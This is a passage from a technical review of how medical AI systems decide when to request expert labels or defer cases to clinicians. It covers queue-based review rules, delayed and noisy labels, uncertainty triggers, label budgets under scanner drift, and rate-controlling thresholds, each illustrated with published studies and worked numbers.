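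Lykouris and Weng use a simple case to show that sending nothing for review and sending everything both fail. One post arrives in each period, and the reviewer finishes a review in half of all periods. If the system sends nothing, every mistake lasts for the post's whole lifetime. If it sends everything, the queue grows by one post every two periods. If posts have a lifetime of 100 periods, those arriving after about period 100 will wait longer than that for review, and before long the reviewer is correcting only posts that nobody sees. Under both policies, the average loss exceeds the achievable loss by an amount that grows in proportion to the lifetime.

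Their rule sends a post for review when

β × r × lifetime ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting,

where r is the expected harm per period from leaving the classifier's decision unreviewed and β is a scaling constant. With two types of post and a lifetime of 100, β is about 0.07. A type with r = 0.3 then qualifies while no more than two such posts are waiting, and a type with r = 0.05 qualifies only when none are. The excess loss now grows with the square root of the lifetime, so a lifetime four times as long doubles it instead of quadrupling it.

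This rule suits a hospital better than KL-PBD in one respect. It needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing and allows both to change over time, as they do between a weekday morning and a Sunday night. KL-PBD assumes that their distributions stay the same.

So far the rule takes r as known. Having to learn r creates a new problem for the classifier, which Lykouris and Weng illustrate with texts and videos. Half of the texts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but videos have a much shorter lifetime. Reviewers always take the next post from the longest queue, which is always the queue of texts, so they never review a video. Without any labels for videos, the classifier keeps them all. This happens even when the system uses the largest plausible estimate of each review's benefit, because the estimate includes only the benefit to the post under review.

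They solve this with a separate queue for the posts whose labels would teach the classifier most, which are those of a type it cannot yet confidently keep or remove. This queue holds one post at a time, and the reviewer takes that post before any other. The number of these reviews grows only logarithmically with the length of the stream. In a hospital, the same method would ensure that scans from a new machine got some labels even on a day full of urgent deferrals. But few departments would let a teaching request go ahead of a suspected bleed. Adding one teaching request an hour to the queue of 10 requests an hour also doubles the mean wait.

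The classifier in this work only estimates the average harm for each type of post, or fits a linear rule to the posts' features, so it cannot forget the way a neural network can. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that the average harm of each type never changes.

### Labels that miss the training deadline

In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) studies training with a deadline. The system trains only on labels that arrive within a fixed window and never receives the rest. If it sends n requests and a share q of the answers arrive in time, the data are equivalent to roughly n × q labels. For example, 1,000 requests with 60% answered on time are equivalent to about 600 labels.

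A hospital could pay to speed up some of the answers. Gaikwad proves that speeding up B randomly chosen labels raises the effective number of labels from n × q to n × q + B, up to a constant factor. By this formula, 100 faster answers would raise it from 600 to 700. The actual gain would be only about 40 labels, because about 60 of those 100 answers would have arrived in time anyway.

It is better to request expert labels for cases whose answers would otherwise be late. Gaikwad's rule scores each case by multiplying the disagreement among models that fit the labels so far by the chance that the answer will miss the window. Disagreement is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of models that predict a bleed. A scan that splits the models evenly and has an 80% chance of a late answer scores 0.20. A scan that splits them nine to one scores 0.09 even if its answer is certain to be late. In simulations,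 the rule outperformed random choice and the use of either factor alone at every budget. The rule's guarantee covers how many wrong models the labels rule out, but not the accuracy of the resulting model.

The theory treats each delay as independent of the number of requests. But with the same staff, moving 100 requests to the front of the queue pushes the others back, and some of those may then miss the deadline. The gain is real only if the money buys extra clinician time.

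Late labels are also unlikely to be a random sample. If radiologists answer obvious bleeds within minutes and leave the doubtful scans for later, the labels that arrive in time will contain too many bleeds. Gaikwad simulated delays that depended on the correct answer. Discarding the late cases, or counting them as negative, left an excess error of about 2.5 percentage points that persisted with more data. Giving more weight to the kinds of label that usually arrive late removed this error. The simulation used known delay probabilities, which a hospital would have to estimate.

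A short training deadline can also do harm by favouring early labels, which are less accurate. A radiologist's first impression is available sooner than a final report, but is more likely to be wrong. Gaikwad modelled labels whose error rate falls exponentially with waiting time. The collection period was fixed, so longer waits left fewer usable cases. Excess error fell from 6.8 percentage points with no wait to almost nothing at an intermediate wait, then rose again as the wait grew longer. Some waiting helped because the model assumes that labels improve quickly, so the result applies only to hospitals where labels do improve quickly.

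### Following only some of the cases

For some cases the correct answer comes only from follow-up, such as a later scan, and a hospital can follow only so many patients at once. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, consider a system that can track at most K pending cases. The model stays fixed, and the feedback adjusts a single cutoff. In their tumour test, the system marks every pixel whose tumour probability is above the cutoff. If it missed more of a tumour than the target allows, it lowers the cutoff to mark more pixels next time, and if it missed less, it raises the cutoff.

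A system that tracks only the K most recent cases learns only from feedback that arrives quickly. To avoid this, Wang and Simeone give each case a random time at which the system will stop tracking it. If feedback arrives before then, the system divides the feedback's effect by the probability that it would still have been tracking the case. For example, if it tracks a quarter of cases until their feedback arrives, each of those counts four times to make up for the three it dropped.

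With the best choice of stopping times, the gap between the average error and the target shrinks roughly as (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), where d is the longest delay, counted in cases, T is the total number of cases, and K is the number of cases the system can track at once. If d/T is 0.01, this expression equals 0.1 when the system can track one case, 0.025 when it can track four, and 0.01 when it can track them all. The K needed to match unlimited tracking grows only with the logarithm of T/d.

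The tumour test used 2,151 images, a mean delay of 32 cases and a target of missing 10% of tumour pixels. The scheme that tracked the most recent cases missed nearly all of the tumour when it had room for one case, and it needed room for eight to reach the target. The randomised scheme approached the target faster at every small capacity tested, but it marked larger areas when capacity was low, so more healthy tissue counted as tumour.

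*Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a system that learns which of several options to choose. If the system eventually sees how every option would have performed, and the delay is always d rounds, it needs to track only a constant number of rounds, however long the delay. Regret still grows with the square root of d + 1, so it is four times as large with a delay of 15 rounds as with no delay.

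In both works, however, the feedback delay does not depend on how many cases the system tracks. This is reasonable when the feedback comes from a follow-up scan that is already scheduled, but wrong when it comes from a radiologist, because each open request delays the next answer.

### When the queue cannot absorb the drift

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies a system in which a model's reliability drifts and experts have limited capacity. During drift, its policy lowers the threshold for sending cases to the experts and lets the queue grow temporarily. When the arrival rate and drift are together too great, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely.

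For example, suppose the clinician can answer 12 requests an hour, and a scanner fault raises the number of scans that need a human answer from 10 an hour to 14. The backlog grows by two an hour, so an eight-hour shift adds 16 requests, or 80 minutes of work. If the fault lasts one day, the clinician can clear the backlog once requests drop. If it persists, the hospital must add staff or accept more errors until an update restores the model's accuracy. The labels for that update have to come through the same queue.

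## Which cases to ask about, tested on recorded data

Researchers usually test request policies on stored cases that already have labels. The test program shows the system the cases without their labels. When the system requests a label, the program reveals it, and the system learns from it.

Tests on recorded data use the stored label in place of a clinician's answer, so they leave out delay, fatigue and refusal. They can show which labels help a model, but not whether clinicians in a busy department would supply those labels, or how accurately.

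### Uncertainty scores

Most policies choose cases by a score computed from the model's probabilities. Ma, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Is Complete Labeling Necessary?*, compare the common ones. If p₁ is the highest probability in a prediction and p₂ the second highest, then

least confidence = 1 − p₁

margin = p₁ − p₂

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over all possible answers.

High values of least confidence and entropy mean high uncertainty, and so does a small margin. (This margin is a gap between two probabilities, not the distance from a linear boundary used in the theory of queries.)

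Suppose a CT model gives a scan a probability of 0.6 for no bleeding, 0.3 for bleeding within the brain and 0.1 for bleeding around it. Least confidence is 0.4, the margin is 0.3, and entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.3 bits. A second scan with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has the same least confidence. It is less uncertain by margin, which is 0.4, but more uncertain by entropy, which is 1.37 bits. When there are only two possible answers, as in a yes-or-no question about bleeding, all three scores rank cases in the same order, so the choice of score affects only where the threshold goes.

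All three take the model's probabilities at face value, and a poorly calibrated network can give a high probability to a wrong answer. Another approach is to run the model several times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run, and measure how far the runs disagree:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

Two scans can have the same average predicted probability of bleeding, 0.5, but different levels of disagreement between runs. If every run gives 0.5 on the first scan, the average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1 on the second scan, each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. More labels might settle the second scan but are less likely to help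 with the first, because every run gives a probability of 0.5. An ensemble uses the same formula with separately trained networks in place of the runs, which takes more computation.

If dropout's random changes to the network are too small, all the runs can agree even on a case close to the decision boundary, where they should disagree. *SoQal* (Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton, 2020) points out this problem and suggests also altering the input slightly and checking whether the output changes.

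### Fixed thresholds

Rajaraman, Zamzmi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Segmenting Tuberculosis-Consistent Findings in Frontal Chest X-rays*, used trial and error to set a fixed uncertainty threshold above which cases would go to an expert. Their model outlines signs of tuberculosis, and its uncertainty scores stabilized after about 30 dropout runs per image. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.7, because performance held steady up to that point and fell beyond it as the model began to keep highly uncertain cases. The test set had only 33 images, so a few unusual X-rays could have changed the best threshold. The system referred cases but did not learn from the answers.

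In *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021) instead chose a threshold based on what the entropy score means. Their algorithm assigns each 30-second segment of a night's brain-wave recording to one of five sleep stages, so entropy ranges from 0 to 2.32 bits. They set the threshold at 1 bit, the entropy when two stages are equally likely and the other three are ruled out. Across 20 recordings, this threshold flagged from 18% to 81% of the night, and it tended to flag more in patients with severe sleep apnoea.

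The study is valuable because it measured the benefit both with stored labels and with a human reviewer. Tested on stored labels alone, the policy would have looked like a clear success. Kang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with a full expert scoring, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The algorithm alone averaged 0.55. When they replaced its label on every flagged segment with the stored expert label, the average rose to 0.83, which is the gain their abstract reports. When a sleep technician reviewed the flagged segments instead, the average was 0.54. Agreement fell in seven of the 20 patients, and in the patient with 81% of segments flagged, it dropped from 0.55 to 0.15.

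A fixed threshold also doesn't control the number of requests. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) tests a controller that adjusts the threshold according to the gap between the actual request rate and a target. The controller performed about as well as a fixed threshold on a stream of everyday objects. In *WISE-ATTA* (2026), the system first picks batches from the stream, then uses signs of drift to choose one case in each picked batch and requests a label for it.

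### Asking near a moving boundary

A classifier trained on four kinds of skin lesion will assign one of those four to any picture of skin, even if it shows a disease that was not in the training data. An out-of-distribution detector tries to catch such images by giving each image a score, lower for unfamiliar ones, and rejecting those below a cutoff. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of physician answers to improve such a detector while it runs.

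Their method, also called CHILD, first estimates where the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images lies. After each case it takes all the scores so far and looks for the split into a low group and a high group that maximises

share in low group × share in high group × (difference between the group averages)².

Otsu's method finds the best split between low and high scores without using labels. With scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it puts the boundary between 0.2 and 0.7. The boundary moves as new scores come in, but it is calculated from every score since the start, so it will respond slowly to a change that comes after thousands of cases.

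The system requests reviews only for cases that score at or just above the boundary, which the detector would narrowly accept as familiar. Ye and colleagues chose this side because accepting an unfamiliar disease is more dangerous than rejecting a familiar one. The review interval starts at the boundary, and its width is the gap between the lowest score so far and the score that 1% of cases fall below. If these are 0.10 and 0.16 and the boundary is 0.50, the system requests reviews for scores from 0.50 to 0.56 while it has budget left. The physician gives a diagnosis, and the system checks whether the model was trained on that diagnosis.

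The answers do not change the model's weights, so they cannot cause forgetting in the usual sense. Instead, the system stores a numerical summary of each reviewed image in one of two caches, familiar or unfamiliar. It compares every new image with the most similar entry in each cache and adjusts the score:

new score = old score + 0.08 × (similarity to familiar − similarity to unfamiliar + H).

If the closest match has a similarity of at least 0.8, H is +1 when the match is familiar and −1 when it is unfamiliar. Otherwise, H is 0. Suppose an image scores 0.55, with similarities of 0.7 to a familiar case and 0.9 to an unfamiliar one. The adjustment is 0.08 × (−0.2 − 1), or about −0.10, which lowers the score to 0.45. If the cutoff is 0.50, the detector rejects the image, which it would have accepted without the adjustment.

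Ye and colleagues tested this on four public collections. They used the stored diagnoses in place of physicians and allowed reviews of at most 5% of cases. SD-198 and ISIC 2019 contain skin images. They treated 40 categories in SD-198 as familiar and 158 as unfamiliar (a set-up known as Skin-40), and in ISIC 2019 they treated four as familiar and four as unfamiliar (ISIC-4). NCT-CRC contains slides of bowel tissue, and BreakHis contains slides of breast tumours.

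The main measure was FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts as familiar when its cutoff is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. CHILD reduced the average from 72.63%, for the best existing detector in the comparison, to 60.26%, but on average it still accepted most images of unfamiliar diseases.

To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues also chose the reviewed cases at random and used the answers in the same way.

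| FPR95 | No reviews | Random cases reviewed | Cases near the boundary reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC-4 | 85.4% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin-40 | 75.7% | 82.0% | 73.7% |
| NCT-CRC | 51.3% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| BreakHis | 78.1% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Average | 72.6% | 62.5% | 60.3% |

Random selection produced about 10 of the 12 percentage points of improvement, so on average most of the gain came from how the system used the answers rather than which cases it asked about. On the bowel slides, random selection did better than selection near the boundary, possibly because the cases near the boundary looked alike. But on Skin-40 and BreakHis, reviewing random cases left the detector worse than no reviews, and choosing cases avoided that harm. Whether choosing cases helped also depended on the correction. When the correction used only the similarity difference, without the H term, random selection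 averaged 71.0% and selection near the boundary averaged 66.0%.

Ye and colleagues varied the review budget only on ISIC-4, where one measure of performance was close to its ceiling with 1% of cases reviewed, and reviews beyond 5% added little. For a department with 400 scans a day, 1% to 5% is 4 to 20 reviews. Their explanation is that further cases from the same narrow interval repeat what the cache already holds. Performance might level off later under a policy that spreads its requests more widely, or in a system that retrains a whole network, since retraining usually needs more labels than adjusting one score.

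### Asking a clinician or using the model's own label

A system can also save clinicians' time by labelling some cases itself. It trains on the model's own answer, known as a pseudo-label, as if it were correct. When Ye and colleagues used pseudo-labels in place of physician answers, average FPR95 was 70.4%, so most of the benefit disappeared.

Kiyasseh and colleagues built a more selective system, SoQal, which learns to classify heart rhythms from electrical recordings or pulse signals. At regular intervals, it picks the 2% of the remaining unlabelled cases that look most informative, then decides for each whether to request a label or assign its own.

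A second network makes that decision. It trains on the labelled cases, where the main network's errors are known, and gives each case a number between 0 and 1 that should be high when the main network is wrong. SoQal fits one bell curve to these numbers for the cases the main network got right and another for those it got wrong. If the curves overlap too much, the second network cannot yet distinguish errors from correct answers, so the system requests every label. Once the curves separate, the system requests a label only when the "wrong" curve is higher at that case's number. For example, if the curves have equal spread and centres at 0.3 and 0.6, it requests labels for cases above 0.45. This threshold shifts as training moves the curves.

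Kiyasseh and colleagues compared SoQal with a fixed entropy threshold and with a rule that requests many labels at first and fewer later. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, where guessing scores 50%. With cases picked by dropout disagreement, SoQal scored 62.1%, 70.7% and 72.1% on three datasets, while the better of the two alternatives scored 49.6%, 60.9% and 67.3%. SoQal also relied less on the expert. On the fourth dataset, every method scored close to 50%, probably because training began with labelled recordings from only 20 patients, too few for a model that had to distinguish 12 rhythms.

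SoQal also tolerated wrong labels. In one test, Kiyasseh and colleagues replaced 80% of the expert's labels with plausible wrong ones, and AUC was still about 59%, higher than either alternative achieved with perfect labels. This is a weak comparison, because both alternatives performed at about chance on that dataset. The noise level also stayed constant throughout the test. The researchers acknowledge that a physician is likely to tire and become less consistent, which their framework ignores.

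The second network can only learn the kinds of mistake found in the labelled cases. If a new monitor distorts the signal in a way that none of those cases show, the system may be most likely to use its own labels when they have become unreliable.

### Choosing cases for a rehearsal memory

In the tests so far, the system either did not retrain or drew from a pool of similar recordings. *Continual Deep Active Learning for Medical Imaging* (Daniel, Verdelho and colleagues, 2025) tests RBACA, a replay-based system that keeps training as the source of its images changes. RBACA extends the scanner-adaptation method of Perkonigg and colleagues. It groups incoming images by appearance. When enough images fit no existing group, it forms a new one and requests labels for them. For an image from a known group, it can request a label when uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The labels go into a rehearsal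 memory shared among the groups, and RBACA can use any of several rules to choose what to discard when the memory is full.

The test stream was 4,322 heart MRI slices from five hospitals, presented one hospital at a time. The main task was to outline parts of the heart, and the program revealed stored outlines on request. Daniel and colleagues scored each version by averaging its final accuracy, the change in accuracy on earlier hospitals after later training, and the benefit of earlier training for new hospitals. They tried several uncertainty thresholds with a budget of 430 labels.

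| Threshold | Labels used | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 430 | 0.426 |
| 0.0225 | 273 | 0.426 |
| 0.025 | 427 | 0.437 |
| 0.0275 | 234 | 0.423 |
| 0.03 | 64 | 0.424 |
| 0.05 | 52 | 0.427 |

Using 427 labels instead of 52 raised the score by only 0.01. A higher threshold did not always reduce requests. Raising it from 0.0225 to 0.025 increased the number of labels from 273 to 427, probably because each label changes the model and therefore the scores of all later cases. Daniel and colleagues preferred 0.025 because it made the budget last almost to the end of the stream, so the memory included cases from later hospitals. They found this threshold by running the same stream repeatedly, which a hospital cannot do with future patients.

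The memory mattered far more than the threshold. With 108 labels, RBACA reached a Dice score of 0.727, where Dice measures the overlap between two outlines from 0 to 1, and the method it extends reached 0.709. A network trained on all the labels from each hospital in turn, with no memory, reached only 0.554. RBACA's small advantage over the older method should be discounted somewhat, because Daniel and colleagues tried up to 128 combinations of settings for RBACA at each budget and memory size and reported the best. Only two of the nine best combinations used the uncertainty threshold. The other seven used the older method's rule for choosing cases.

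On a harder task, diagnosing heart disease from the same images, the combined score was misleading. RBACA's F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the diseases, was about 0.12, while plain training without a memory reached 0.31. The combined score still ranked RBACA higher because it forgot very little, whereas the plain network lost most of what it had learned about earlier hospitals. But RBACA had also learned very little, and Daniel and colleagues accept that it falls short of medical standards on this task.

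### Whether choosing beats random selection

In imaging, random selection can work as well as more deliberate strategies. Ma and colleagues compared eight strategies for a model that finds new multiple sclerosis lesions by comparing two MRI scans of the same patient. On a public dataset, random selection did best. With 8% of the training slices labelled, it gave a Dice score of 0.485, close to the 0.497 from labelling all of them. Two simple uncertainty scores, least confidence and margin, gave 0.371 and 0.358. Most slices show no new lesion, and Ma and colleagues suspect that these two scores select too few of the slices that do. On a larger hospital dataset with 5% labelled, all eight strategies gave Dice scores between 0.58 and 0.63, with random selection in the middle.

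*nnActive* (2025), a large comparison on three-dimensional scans, found that uncertainty-based methods clearly beat plain random selection. But random patches of a scan are often empty background, and when random selection was made to draw some of its patches from the organs or tumours of interest, no uncertainty-based method reliably beat it. The uncertain patches also contained more of the tissue that experts have to outline, so each one probably took longer to label. Two policies that make the same number of requests can therefore take up quite different amounts of expert time. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) reports that a newer method, ClaSP PE, beat both random and uncertainty-based selection more consistently than its rivals did on the same benchmark.

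The balance may shift as the model improves. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, trained a model to find small lesions in retinal photographs from the National Medical Center in Seoul. Two ophthalmologists could label about 50 images in each of eight rounds, which took the labelled set from 81 images to the whole collection of 481. Kim and colleagues compared four ways to choose each batch: at random, by lowest average confidence, by a mix of 70% low-confidence and 30% random images, and by a score that combined low confidence with variation across ten dropout runs.

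Their main measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds lesions without raising false alarms. A lesion counted as found if the model's box overlapped the expert's by at least half.

| Labelled images | Random | Low confidence | Mixed | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 131 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 231 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
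| 331 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 431 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 481 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first round, random selection added 0.11, while selection by low confidence or dropout added nothing. A model trained on only 81 images estimates its own uncertainty poorly. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend selecting cases at random at the start and using a mix of uncertainty and diversity later.

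The evidence for random selection early on is stronger than the evidence for switching. The mixed strategy's lead over random selection at 431 images was not statistically significant across three repetitions. The lead was 0.04, and results varied by 0.05 to 0.08 between repetitions, so chance could easily account for much of it. At that point each strategy had left out only 50 of the 481 images, so any two training sets differed by at most 50 images. The collection was too small to show what a mature model would gain from choosing among thousands of new images.

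No strategy wins everywhere, so a hospital could try several before choosing one. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) fits a learning curve to each strategy during a pilot and uses it to predict how many labels that strategy will need to reach a clinical target. On four imaging tasks, a pilot using 15% to 30% of the planned budget identified the best strategy, which needed up to 82% fewer labels than a poor one. In a live trial, however, the hospital would have to pay for the labels that each strategy requests, and drift after the pilot could change which strategy is best.

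### Confident errors

Confident errors, which never set off an uncertainty trigger, were common in the sleep study. Even when Kang and colleagues corrected every flagged segment perfectly, agreement with the expert scoring reached only 0.83, because the algorithm had not flagged the remaining errors. It gave the wrong stage to 35% of the deep-sleep segments that it scored with confidence, nearly always the next lighter stage. For the lightest stage of sleep, the uncertainty score (entropy) averaged 1.11 bits in wrongly scored segments and 1.32 bits in correctly scored ones, so a higher threshold would have tended to send the reviewer segments that were already right.

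More sophisticated triggers reduce this problem but do not remove it. CHILD requests reviews only for cases that score just above its boundary, so a new disease that closely resembles a familiar one can score too high for review. The system will correct that error only if the case also resembles one that has been reviewed. SoQal's second network can detect a confident error if similar errors appear among the labelled cases. When it misses one, SoQal trains on the wrong answer, which is worse than leaving the case out. Finding new kinds of error requires some requests made regardless of score, such as random reviews.

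### Cases that experts cannot settle

An uncertainty trigger also keeps selecting cases that experts disagree on. Kim and colleagues make this point about retinal images, where the same model output can count as right or wrong depending on which specialist supplies the reference answer. The trigger will therefore collect labels that are less reliable than average.

Tests on recorded data hide this unreliability because they treat the stored label as the truth. Suppose 60% of radiologists would call a scan a bleed and 40% would not. Two radiologists chosen at random would agree on it only 52% of the time, but the policy gets full credit in the test for obtaining whichever answer is on file. This is probably the main reason the sleep technician added nothing on average when the stored labels had added so much. Many of the flagged segments were on the border between wakefulness and light sleep,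 where human scorers often disagree.

Kang and colleagues then limited the review to segments where the uncertainty was between stages that matter clinically, such as dreaming sleep and deep sleep. Average agreement rose to 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the algorithm alone, and no patient's agreement fell. They added this restriction after seeing the disappointing result of the full review, so it needs a test on new patients. The restriction would also reduce requests by skipping distinctions that don't affect care.

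## How often to ask, tested on recorded data

A stream policy also has to spread its labels over time, because it can run out before they would be most useful. Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and Langs (2021) brought this problem into medical imaging in *Continual Active Learning for Efficient Adaptation of Machine Learning Models*. Their method, CASA (Continual Active Learning for Scanner Adaptation), produced the brain-age results described earlier. Nothing in the data marks when a new scanner arrives, and an expert will label only a fixed number of scans.

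CASA groups scans by style, which reflects texture and contrast more than anatomy. A separate network, trained on other images, detects many visual patterns in each scan. CASA measures how strongly each pair of patterns occurs together and reduces the result to 30 numbers. Scans from the same machine tend to have similar numbers, so CASA adds a new scan to the nearest group if its numbers are close enough to that group's centre.

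A scan that fits no group goes into an outlier memory without a label. Once the memory holds ten scans, CASA searches it for a set of scans that all resemble one another. If it finds one, the set becomes a new group, and CASA requests labels for every scan in it. CASA deletes any outlier that joins no group within a fixed number of training steps. A single blurred scan therefore takes no expert time, whereas an uncertainty trigger would probably request a label for it.

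CASA also has a stopping rule. Before it trains on a newly labelled scan, it checks how well the model does on that scan. When average performance on a group's latest labelled scans reaches a target, CASA requests no more labels for that group. For predicting age from brain scans, the target was an average error below five years. Relaxing it to seven years made the final model worse overall. The rule cannot reopen a finished group, so if radiologists later changed what they report on that group's scans, CASA would get no labels reflecting the change.

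Perkonigg and colleagues tested a fuller version on three tasks: outlining parts of the heart on 4,298 MRI slices, finding lung nodules on 883 CT images and predicting age from 1,892 brain scans. In each task, the images came from four scanners or data sources in turn, and the expert could label one image in ten. The table shows results on the last source. Higher Dice scores and average precision are better.

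| | Before the stream | Every tenth image labelled | Uncertainty sampling | CASA | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, Dice score | 0.340 | 0.564 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Nodules, average precision | 0.159 | 0.184 | 0.180 | 0.229 | 0.454 |
| Age, error in years | 15.86 | 15.54 | 12.92 | 6.54 | 5.99 |

CASA's advantage is clear on the age task but not on the heart task, where its lead of 0.024 over uncertainty sampling is small compared with a standard deviation of 0.158 across five runs. CASA also balanced its rehearsal memory among the groups, while the other two methods ended the heart task with a memory full of images from the first scanner, so some of CASA's lead may come from which labels it kept rather than when it requested them.

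### A budget that runs out

With one heart slice in twenty labelled, CASA had about 215 labels and used them all before scans from the last scanner, made by Canon, appeared. Uncertainty sampling had only a few left by then. Regular sampling did best because it kept labelling every twentieth slice to the end, including about 38 Canon slices. Even with one slice in ten labelled, one of the five CASA runs ran out of labels before the Canon scans arrived.

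The model also performed worst on the Canon scans. Before the stream began, its Dice score was 0.690 on the second scanner and 0.718 on the third, but only 0.340 on Canon. CASA had used up its labels on scanners where the model already performed fairly well.

The brain-age task gave the opposite result. In the first CASA paper, Perkonigg and colleagues found that CASA's advantage over regular sampling grew as the budget shrank, down to 85 labels for 1,702 scans. In that stream the second scanner came early and supplied only 146 scans, of which regular sampling at one in twenty would label about seven. CASA detected the new scanner and concentrated its labels there. Concentrating labels thus worked for an early, brief change but failed when the largest change came last, and a hospital can't know in advance which it will face.

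Most departments also run several scanners at once. When Perkonigg and colleagues shuffled the heart slices so that all four scanners appeared throughout, regular sampling reached a Dice score of 0.745 on Canon, uncertainty sampling 0.740 and CASA 0.652. CASA relies on outliers from a new scanner arriving close together, and in a shuffled stream they are too spread out. A real department falls somewhere between the two tests, since its scanners run in parallel but each new one starts on a particular day.

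### Yes-or-no questions during surgery

Asking too often is a bigger problem when the expert is in the middle of an operation. In *Stream-based active learning for surgical AI*, Just, Jenke and colleagues (2026) tested policies that would ask a surgeon yes-or-no questions about the current video frame, such as whether a pair of scissors is in view. After each operation, the system trains a new model on all the labels collected so far, so forgetting is much less of a concern.

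One set of recordings showed robot-assisted removal of the oesophagus. These operations lasted four and a half hours on average, and the target was one question every 16 minutes, or about 17 per operation. The other set, Cholec80, showed gallbladder removals, with a target of one question a minute. Each rate is for a single classifier, which recognises one instrument or structure. Each type of operation had six classifiers, so running them all would produce about six questions a minute during gallbladder surgery.

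The policy, VeSSAL*, is a corrected version of an earlier one called VeSSAL. For each frame, it calculates how training would change the model if the model's own answer were correct. This change, called a gradient, is large when the model is unsure, and its direction depends on what the frame looks like. VeSSAL* then measures D, the distance between this gradient and those of the frames already chosen, in units of their spread. The probability of a request is

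q × (1 + D²) / (1 + average D²),

where q is the target rate and the average covers all frames. Suppose q is 1 in 60 and the average D² is 3. A frame with a D² of 11 then has a 1 in 20 chance of a request, and a frame with a D² of 0 has a 1 in 240 chance. Across all frames the average works out at q, so the policy can hold its rate without a threshold. As with the randomised rule of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, no frame is ever completely excluded. The average has to come from earlier unlabelled videos of the same type of operation, however, so drift could still push the rate off target.

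For comparison, Just and colleagues set an uncertainty threshold that one frame in 60 exceeded in a separate set of gallbladder videos. In the test, this threshold led to 1.31 times as many label requests as allowed, with a standard deviation of 0.67 across classifiers and operations. A threshold on dropout disagreement led to 1.23 times as many. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so when one crosses a threshold, the next few usually do too. VeSSAL* with feature normalisation led to 1.02 times the allowed number of requests, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

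An overshoot of 31% can overwhelm an expert. It would turn 10 requests an hour into 13, more than the 12 that the clinician in the queueing example can answer.

Feature normalisation helped keep the request rate on target more than the corrected formula did. It is an extra training objective that pushes the network's internal description of the frames towards a bell curve. On the oesophagus videos, the original VeSSAL used 89% of its allowance. The corrected formula raised that to 91%, and adding normalisation raised it to 97%.

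Normalisation also accounts for much of the gain in accuracy. After 15 gallbladder operations, VeSSAL* with normalisation had an F1 score 7.7% higher than regular sampling without it. The lead was 3.2% when regular sampling had the same normalisation. That is still useful, since VeSSAL* needed only ten operations to overtake the score that normalised regular sampling reached after 15.

Most of the gain on the oesophagus videos came from one instrument, a pair of curved scissors visible in 2.8% of frames. With 17 questions per operation, sampling at regular intervals would include these scissors about once every two operations. Choosing which frames to ask about matters most for rare findings like this, which a hospital can't expect to collect by asking at fixed intervals.

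All the answers came from stored labels, so the test interrupted no surgeon. A real system might not need to either, because the model doesn't change until the operation is over, so a label given in the first hour can't improve its output for that patient. The surgeon could answer the same questions afterwards from the recording, much as frames were labelled offline in an earlier prospective study. Interrupting the surgeon would be worthwhile only if answers given during the operation were better, which nobody tested here.

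### Holding a target rate

The uncertainty threshold led to more label requests than the budget allowed because it was set on earlier videos and not updated. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for image and sound models on very small chips, using development data to choose a threshold that keeps the share of cases the model declines to answer below a cap. That threshold works only while new cases resemble the development data.

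A controller moves the threshold after every case instead. The simplest rule is

new threshold = old threshold + step × (request − target rate),

where "request" is 1 if the system requested a label and 0 if it did not. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.02, each request raises the threshold by 0.019 and each silent case lowers it by 0.001. It takes 19 silent cases to cancel out one request, which gives one request in 20.

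If a scanner upgrade raises the query rate to 20%, the threshold at first rises by an average of 0.003 per scan. After 50 scans it could be almost 0.15 higher, and the rise slows as requests become rarer. If 100 cases in a row pass without a request, the threshold falls by 0.1. The system will therefore eventually request labels even if the model is confident about every case. These requests take some expert time but may uncover errors the model was confident about.

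This rule limits how far the number of requests can be from its target, whatever order the cases arrive in. The number of requests over any period equals 5% of the cases, plus the change in the threshold divided by 0.02. If uncertainty scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold can't move by more than 1.02, so the total can't miss its target by more than 51 requests. Over 10,000 scans, that means between 449 and 551 requests. On a single day with 400 scans and a target of 20, the rule allows as many as 71, so the hospital would still need a daily cap.

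A step of 0.2 reduces the largest possible miss to six requests, but each request then raises the threshold by 0.19. The system would probably not ask about a second doubtful scan a few minutes later. That is acceptable if the label is only for training, but it would be dangerous for deferrals, because a patient's chance of a second look would depend on whether the previous patient had needed one.

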